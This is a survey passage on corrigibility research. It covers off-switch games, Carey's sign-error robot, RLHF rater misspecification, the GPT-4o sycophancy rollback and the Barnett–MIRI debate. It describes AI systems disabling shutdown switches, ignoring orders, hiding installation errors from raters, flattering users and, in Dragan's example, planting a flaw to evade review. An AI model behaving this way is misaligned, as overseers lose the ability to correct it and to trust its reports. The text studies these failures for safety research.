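In general, if U is the value of the action, deferring beats the better of the other two options by

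min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

The left-hand term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 0.6 and 0.8, so deferring is better by 0.6. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. So if the human judges perfectly, the robot never has a reason to disable its switch.

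Real people make mistakes. The table shows how often the person can be wrong before the robot does better by not deferring, assuming the action is still worth either +1 or −2.

| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 18% |
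| 1% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

Above the limit, the most uncertain robot switches itself off and the other two act without permission. A confident robot therefore tolerates very little human error. It also tolerates very little inconvenience, since asking gains the robot in the last row only 0.02 points. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this inconvenience as one penalty when the AI asks and another when the person checks, so asking is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of correction outweighs both.

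*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant may book a hotel for its owner. The assistant estimates that the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer misleads the assistant more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because of a bad phone line or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants, booking without asking is worth more on average. Neth adds that some agents would decline even free and reliable information. This can be rational for an agent that is not certain to update its beliefs correctly, and most real agents will only approximate exact Bayesian updating because it is so hard to compute.

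A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Designers also cannot make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and forcing it to defer more reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also noted that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

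### A robot that can imagine only good outcomes

The result depends on the true value being among those the robot considers possible. Suppose the action is really worth −2, but the robot considers only +1 and +3, with even odds. It estimates that acting is worth 2. It estimates that deferring to a perfect judge is also worth 2, because it expects such a judge to always say yes. Any penalty for asking, however small, then makes the robot prefer to act. If the robot models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, deferring is worth only about 1.8, and it prefers to act even with no penalty.

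Pressing the switch does not correct the robot. According to its model, a person presses the switch by mistake 27% of the time if the action is worth +1, and 5% of the time if it is worth +3. One press therefore raises the robot's probability that the action is worth +1 from 50% to 85%, and further presses bring it closer to 100%. The robot's estimate of the action's value can never fall below +1, so it attributes every press to human error.

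If the list also includes −2, with a starting probability of only 1%, the action's estimated value falls below zero after three presses in a row and the robot no longer chooses to go ahead. The robot's aim is the same in both versions, so this example passes the correction test, at least in theory.

In a discussion of Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Gleave gives an everyday example of the same problem. (A "corrigible" system lets people correct it or shut it down.) An assistant is convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream, but she asks for chocolate. The assistant could conclude that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes, and bring vanilla.

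The list of concepts a robot can represent might also shrink over time. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure could lose the ability to represent concepts such as consent or harm. Human corrections involving those concepts would then look like noise to the agent. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

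### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a small game in which a programming mistake keeps a robot from letting itself be switched off. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. If θ is 1, the risky option is worth −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the risky option at 2 + 52θ.

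For the faulty robot, the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the person orders. Adding a shutdown button partway along the risky path makes no difference, because shutting down is worth 0. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. The remaining cases add at most about 1.45 to the average, so no strategy lets the person break even.

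Carey chose the 10% figure. If only 1% of robots had the error, the average would be about +1.2, but the person would still be unable to stop a faulty robot. The case passes the correction test because the mistake is in the robot's formula for what people want, and the same robot with the correct sign follows the person's orders. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar trouble.

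None of this contradicts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey objects to relying on the theorem, because an off switch is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, and the programmers' work on the robot's beliefs is one of those safeguards.

### What disobedience reveals

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can choose whether to follow it. The robot uses the orders to infer what the person wants, then does whatever its estimate favours. They proved that if the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, this robot does better on average than one that always obeys, which requires it to disobey some of the time.

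They then simulated robots with wrong models. Each action had a set of features, and the person's preferences were weights on those features. Robots whose models lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually learned the right preferences. A wrong β was again harmless if the robot used the weights that best explained the person's orders, but it could change the actions of a robot that also relied on a prior.

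When a robot's model favours disobeying an order, the robot can treat that as a warning that the model is missing a feature. Suppose the robot's model of hotel guests includes only a room's size and price, and it offers rooms of 20, 30 and 40 square metres for $100, $150 and $200. No weighting of size and price makes the middle room better than both of the others. A guest who orders the middle room probably cares about something the model leaves out, such as the view.

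Milli and colleagues gave a robot a way to test whether its model was missing features. A robot that fits its weights to a single order will follow that order if any weights could make it the best choice, so a robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. Their robot obeyed ten orders while checking whether the weights inferred from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If those weights led to a different action too often, it kept obeying from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

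Carey pointed out that a robot can pass the test with a wrong model of people, because good predictions can hide the mistake, as they did with the raters in the Linda puzzle. A robot that cannot distinguish a better action from a worse one might record both as the same action. It would predict the person's choices perfectly and pass the test, then perform the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

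### Broader beliefs, or a separate rule

One reply to Carey is to give robots broader beliefs. Milli and colleagues' simulations support this, since extra features in a robot's model did much less harm than missing ones. Carey doubts that designers can make the beliefs broad enough, because the robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute Bayesian updates over all possible worlds and values, so designers have to use approximations, which might leave out something important. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the off-switch paper, has pointed out that broad uncertainty also doesn't solve the problem of systematically biased feedback.

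A robot also becomes less uncertain as it learns. Once it has learned all it can from watching people, it has nothing to gain from their objections, and if it foresees this, it may avoid being shut down in the meantime. Critics of the proposal call this the problem of fully updated deference. Avoiding shutdown might be harmless if the robot has learned what people really want. But if their true preferences were never among those it considered possible, it will end up confidently wrong, like the bettor who could consider only 20% and 60%.

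Another reply is to look for signs that no model on the list fits. The robot that can consider only +1 and +3 gives ten presses in a row a probability of at most about 1 in 500,000. A possibility missing from its list explains them much better than ten mistaken presses. But designers must add this check themselves and decide what the robot should do when nothing fits, as Milli and colleagues did by having their robot obey. The check also needs data, and a robot that never asks won't see the presses.

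The most direct solution is to make obedience to the switch a separate rule that does not depend on the robot's beliefs about value. In Carey's game, if designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe option and then order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. This yields a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if a path avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the correct robots shut down, so the game yields nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for example because the robot can put the button's parts to another use.

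Carey concluded that designers should aim for a small shutdown module that they can verify on its own, and a robot with no reason to remove it. Later work pursues versions of this idea. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the switch accessible ranked above the task. It proves that the agent defers in a one-round off-switch game even when the human and the agent have different information. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses training, where an agent that has only partly learned its goal may resist further changes to it. The paper constructs goals that give the agent no reason to avoid proper updates or shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) proposes treating a human override as a cost that applies whatever the agent's goal is. It also describes the philosopher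 Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between running for longer and shorter times, which would not need to be uncertain about their goals.

With a separate rule that it must stop when ordered to, the robot doesn't have to agree that it should stop. It still has to recognise the order, and Carey's robot that confuses two actions could put deference first and still defer to the wrong thing. Recognising an order is a much smaller task than modelling everything people want, and engineers can test it directly, so the separate rule looks like the better safeguard.

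### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a robot may have reason to bypass its switch even if its model is correct and the person is perfectly rational. In the original game the person knows everything the robot knows, but in their version each sees something the other does not.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

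| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then no longer stop the legacy code, but she would have made worse decisions about it than the assistant.

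Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run one kind of code without asking. In some games, giving the assistant one more possible message also takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. But if it can tell the person everything it has seen, it can always defer without any loss.

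These results assume a single round, feedback that carries no penalty, and a payoff that captures what the person wants. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The examples show that a fault is hard to diagnose from outside, since a robot that doesn't ask people first may have a wrong model of them or may know something they don't.

A robot also has less reason to defer when the game lasts more than one round. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down, the robot does better by doing nothing that round and proposing something else in the next than by shutting down. They restore obedience by letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down", so that an order to shut down means she wants none of the robot's options. They also doubt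 that anyone wants perfect deference, because a household robot would then have to ask permission before picking up each mug.

### Building assistants on this idea

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they wanted. The assistant plans using its predictions of the finished house and the player's next moves.

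Training required a model of the player. Of eight candidates, the one closest to the standard assumption of Boltzmann rationality was the worst at predicting what real players did. It built 96% of a house in five minutes, while people built 42%. Models that imitated recorded players predicted their moves well but built too slowly, and the best predictor among them completed only 17%. The team chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which predicted nearly as well and built 44%.

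With this simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections, such as when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, and it then removed the other blocks that were too high.

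The assistant's broad model of goals probably helps explain this. For every position in the grid, it estimates a probability for each of ten kinds of block, so it can represent any building the player might want. However, it cannot represent a player who would rather build alone, and the game has no off switch, so these results do not test whether the assistant would accept being shut down.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task succeeded. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would be harder to fool. But the simulated user would then be the model of people used in training, and the assistant would learn its errors. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance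 games to agents that can ask clarifying questions. To make its tests more realistic, it gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the assistant meets.

Even a correct assumption that a person is rational can limit what a robot learns about her goal. Suppose she walks to a door that is the only way to the kitchen and one of two equally good ways to the garden. A robot that initially considers the two destinations equally likely and assumes she is perfectly rational will raise its probability for the kitchen to two-thirds, and it can't get any higher from that choice alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this kind of limit can leave a robot unable to accept correction. The paper's solution is for the person to choose actions that reveal her goal and for the robot to interpret them that way, which adds an assumption about how people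 behave around robots.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for assistance games played over many rounds. Over time, the robot and the person together achieve at least about 63% of the value of the best joint strategy, and the paper proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share. But the guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do.

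*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the programmer's goals. The assistant writes only code that is highly predictable to a language model, and leaves the less predictable design decisions to the programmer. It still depends on predictions of what people will write, but if one is wrong, the programmer can delete a few lines of code without having to correct an estimate of what she wants.

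## Assistants trained on human approval

A programmer can delete a bad suggestion only after noticing it. In RLHF, raters who overlook an error reward the assistant for making it.

### What the formula assumes about raters

RLHF models a rater's choice between two records of what an assistant did by applying the Boltzmann formula to G, the total reward for everything that happened in each record. If the formula is right, enough comparisons determine the difference in G between any two records. Training needs only these differences, because adding the same number to every record's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

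The formula assumes that the rater knows everything that happened, including steps that left no trace in the answer, and pays enough attention that the only errors are random slips. It also assumes that G describes preferences that the rater had before being asked and that do not depend on how the question is asked.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the assumption about taste. People compared unfamiliar texts, and when Wu secretly swapped some of their stated preferences, they missed 91% of the swaps. Their original choices may still have been sensible, but many raters seem to have no firm preference for the formula to measure. Wu also put false labels into the comparisons that train reward models. The reward signal halved when between a sixth and a third of the comparisons had false labels, but the usual accuracy check barely changed, so a developer relying on it would probably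 miss the damage.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of the record. It assumes that each rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares records by their average reward under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as judgements of what really happened, so it learns how good each record looks and trains the assistant to look good.

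In their main example, a user asks an assistant to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The rater sees only the log. If the assistant installs CUDA normally, the log shows either success or an error. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, exactly as if the assistant had never tried to install CUDA.

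Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and suppressing the error loses, say, 1 more. Suppose CUDA installs half the time, and a rater who sees a log that stops after the drivers thinks there is a 10% chance that it hides a failure. A hidden failure scores 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 points in total, so the rater values such a log at 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−5) = 0.4 points.

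| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | Real average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 5.7 |

The last option looks best to raters, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its failures. When the installation fails, the visible error is worth −4 and the silent log looks worth 0.4. If β is 1, raters prefer the silent log 99% of the time, but if they had full information, they would prefer the visible error 73% of the time.

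A silent log looks worth 1 − 6q to a rater who thinks it hides a failure with probability q. This falls below −4 only if q is more than five-sixths, so hiding errors remains advantageous unless the rater is over 83% sure of a cover-up.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, but the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means the assistant hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the rater values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation and showing the result is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF trains the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail.

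Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which the assistant gains approval by making raters overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that if no behaviour is both the best and the one that looks best to raters, RLHF produces at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same log.

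The rater in the first example could have worked out the truth, because the trained assistant never stops after the drivers and so a silent log always means a failure. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly from that, but they consider this unrealistic.

Dragan's (2024) talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* gives an everyday example. A user asks an assistant to reserve a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. In a variant, the assistant never mentions that the restaurant is full and persuades the user to eat somewhere else, which also earns a thumbs-up. In this case the assistant has also changed the user's preference, which the formula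 treats as fixed.

Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the model of the human rater in four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong behaviour. When they gave the training method the rater's beliefs after seeing each log, it found the best behaviour in three of the four settings. They attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the fourth setting, hiding errors remained the preferred behaviour. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings could show only the average value of successful installations with and without suppression. A reward function that strongly favoured successful installations with errors suppressed fitted the ratings as well as the true one did. Even with knowledge of what the rater could not see, the training method could not determine how the rater would have judged it.

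In practice, developers would have to estimate what each rater believes. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in these estimates do little harm if the ratings contain enough information to determine the reward. They also suggest combining a few full inspections, which take more effort, with many partial ones, or letting raters question the assistant about what it did.

### Raters short of time

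Raters can also miss things that are visible to them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

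| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved on either task, so the extra approval mostly went to wrong answers. On questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after training with the first reward model. The language models learned to select or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

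The programming task shows how a reward can reflect raters' limited attention. The students typically ran two or three simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the students' tests despite being partly wrong. The reward was a stand-in for human ratings, but it agreed with the students' judgements almost as well as the students agreed with one another.

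Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that small agents judged mainly on their final results developed several kinds of deception. They reduced the deception by training a monitor to check the full record.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

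OpenAI trains its assistants on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

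OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the assistant's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether people liked the assistant, and the new reward signal had trained the assistant to be liked. The Linda ratings had the same difficulty, since a test drawn from the same raters repeats their errors.

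OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help in another of Dragan's examples, where a person with an addiction prefers, in the moment, the answer that feeds it. It would not help in the restaurant example, where the user may never find out about the other diner. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over such problems even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any training on thumbs-up data risky.

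OpenAI reversed every change at once when it withdrew the update, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The evidence about its role is OpenAI's own assessment, made within days.

### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

People who train language models often blame preference ratings for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this claim on three families of small language models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers checked whether each copy abandoned correct answers when a user objected, sided with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image.

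Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, Tülu 3, it made the models agree with users' opinions more often (92%, up from 85%) but abandon correct answers less often (45%, down from 51%). If larger assistants are similar, even a perfect model of raters would leave most of their sycophancy in place. But none of these developers trained on live thumbs-up data, whereas OpenAI did.

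The scores also depend on how researchers run the tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which ten language models, asked only "are you sure?", changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. It also warns that Yang and colleagues' objection test varies the timing and strength of the objection together, which makes the results harder to interpret.

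In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the bias in human ratings. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in one from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on answers), and 1.5 in one from raters in five countries that was designed to capture diverse values.

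The researchers also looked at cases where the user was wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. When the user's moral or personal claim was invalid, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country dataset, where raters slightly preferred to see the claim challenged. Ratings from users of the public site therefore strongly favoured agreement, unlike the more carefully collected ratings, which fits OpenAI's suspicion about its thumbs-up data.

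Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that an assistant could learn the wrong lesson even from fair ratings. If most users in a dataset are right, the best answers mostly agree with them, and the assistant might learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

Some sycophancy arises only after training. Across 14 language models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

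In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared users' ratings of the language model GPT-5.4-mini under different written instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The assistant was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user.

In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these assistants and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default assistant, which had no special instructions. They rated the extra-flattering assistant no higher than the default. This suggests that user ratings would push an accurate assistant towards today's default behaviour, but there is less sign that they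 would push it much further. However, policy questions have no answer key, so the participants who discussed them had little chance to notice the assistant's accuracy.

*Epistemic Traps*, by Xu and colleagues, presents an equilibrium theory in which sycophancy might persist even where honesty gets more approval. The next section covers this theory.

### Do capable systems already know what people want?

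One objection is that a capable language model knows that nobody wants a stolen reservation, so errors in the model of raters should matter less and less. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), written after the release of GPT-4, makes the best-known version of this case. It was aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for arguing that advanced AI will be very hard to control.

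In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse ordering a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the room because the order left out everything else Mickey cared about. Barnett separated two problems in such stories. The first is specifying a function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and the second is making a system pursue what that function recommends.

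Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Anyone could also read its judgements, so developers could use them as the missing function. MIRI's writers had described this problem as hard, and Barnett thought they should now consider alignment easier than they had believed. Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the second problem was solved.

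In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human will rate thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the system prefers, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes this harder. Barnett answered that the essay had explicitly avoided attributing to MIRI the view that such prediction would be hard.

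Another commenter said that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good would also be short, and would not solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger is slower than the system and lacks the context of its decisions, while a language model built into the system could use everything the system knows. The analogy seems weak on this point, but those who objected assumed that the system would act on the language model's judgement, which is the problem Barnett left open.

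Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models do care about people's preferences. He asked whether this would last in much more powerful systems, or whether they would end up merely maximising human approval. He would be more optimistic if, even without separate filters, users could no longer talk language models out of their safety rules.

Barnett also offered reasons for optimism about the second problem in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. Barnett allows that GPT-4 might only be pretending to have good values, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well. Barnett adds that judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to supervise systems that outperform them at a task. Wen and colleagues' results count against the last argument, because training a model on approval made their raters worse at judging. But the raters had only minutes, and more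 time or better tools might make judging easier again.

### Dragan's answer

Around 2015, Dragan worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. Today Gemini, Google's language model, can infer that the owner probably cares about the house of cards. Dragan now worries that training does not make a system act on such inferences, since RLHF trains it to score well on a reward model instead.

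Stephen McAleese, commenting on Barnett's essay, pointed out that developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should contain all of the language model's knowledge. But training then adjusts the reward model's scores to match the raters' choices. In the CUDA example, raters choose a hidden failure over a visible one 99% of the time, so a reward model that fits their choices will also favour the hidden failure, whatever knowledge it contains.

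Developers could instead ask the language model what people want and train on its answers. Dragan finds this promising but not yet reliable. One test question was whether to make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. The language model answered no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when asked for only a yes or no.

Dragan claims that a better understanding of what people want makes a badly trained system more dangerous. For example, an assistant might be rewarded in training for getting code changes deployed. If it believes that people want as many changes as possible, it will act openly, and they can correct it. But if it can predict that they would object, the best way to get more changes deployed is to keep them from noticing, perhaps by planting a flaw that later lets it skip their review.

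The result of the correction test therefore depends on which model one corrects. The assistant's beliefs are already accurate in this example, so correcting them changes nothing. The developers' model of the raters is wrong, and by the end of training it has produced a wrong goal. Correcting that model before training might prevent the misbehaviour, as it did in most of Lang and colleagues' settings.

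Dragan thinks that keeping a system uncertain about the reward function would solve part of this problem. Suppose raters liked a series of clear answers that all happened to contain a few emojis. The ratings do not show whether they liked the clarity or the emojis, so a system that kept both possibilities open would have no reason to fill its answers with emojis. The same goes for an assistant that learned to agree with users because most users in its training data were right. In both cases, an uncertain system could recognise that the ratings are ambiguous and ask.

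Biased feedback removes this doubt, because each time raters prefer a silent log to a visible error, the system becomes more confident that silence is better. Uncertainty would help only if the system allowed for the possibility that raters cannot see what the log leaves out.

### What each side expects, and what has happened

Barnett predicted in 2023 that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and offered to bet on it. Barnett also expected no dramatic failures on tasks like filling the cauldron. A year later, Barnett held the same view and noted that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

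MIRI's writers expected AI systems to understand people, so good answers to ethical questions do not count against their view. Bensinger did say that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such language ability so early. MIRI's writers expect trouble later, from systems that pursue their goals much more effectively. According to Dragan, faults in the reward stay mild, like too many emojis, as long as systems cannot pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. Once they can, Dragan expects them to hide what they are doing from the people who would stop them.

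Barnett's prediction about instructions has held up fairly well. When OpenAI decided to act on its GPT-4o update, it changed the assistant's written instructions, which reduced much of the harm within a day, before it had finished restoring the old version. In Naveed and Fain's test, an instruction to put accuracy first removed more than half of the errors that GPT-5.4-mini made under pressure.

The same test supports Dragan's distinction. The default assistant and the accurate one were the same language model with the same knowledge, so the default assistant must often have given up answers it could defend, because its training had not made it stand by them.

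Deception has also appeared earlier than Dragan's condition would suggest. The language models that misled raters in Wen and colleagues' study were small and did no long-range planning. Approval training that rewarded whatever the raters missed was enough to produce the deception.

It is less clear whether those language models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the programs that misled the raters. Either the models had no internal sign of the faults, as with a system that has a mistaken belief, or they had one that the detector could not read.

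## Experiments on wrong beliefs that experience does not correct

Economists have worked out conditions in which experience does not correct a mistaken belief, mostly with human decision-makers in mind. In 2026 a group of AI researchers used this theory to explain sycophancy and deception in language models as results of such beliefs, and tested it on six models.

### How a wrong model can outlast the evidence

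When a learner's actions help to decide what data it sees, the best-fitting model can change with its behaviour.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches a second one. Both performances are random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the feedback has no effect. The second performance is usually better after a poor first one and worse after a good one, because extreme results are rare. The instructor overlooks this and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback and some noise, and so concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

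The instructor's own behaviour then strengthens the mistake. Suppose the instructor starts by praising every above-average performance. The next performance is 0.8 points lower on average after praise and 0.8 points higher after criticism, so the instructor begins to criticise slightly above-average performances as well. The instructor now praises only exceptional performances, which are followed by the largest drops. If unfair criticism lowers the instructor's reputation by 1.8 points for every point the performance was above average, beliefs and behaviour match only when the instructor criticises everything up to one standard deviation above average, or 84% of performances. The average drop after praise is then 1.5 points.

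Esponda and Pouzo call this kind of match a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent's actions are the best ones according to its belief, and its belief includes only the models that best fit the data those actions produce. The measure of fit is a weighted KL divergence:

K(θ) = Σ π(a) · D(P_a ‖ M_θ,a)

Here π(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, P_a is the true distribution of results after that action, and M_θ,a is the distribution that model θ predicts. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still fit best. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

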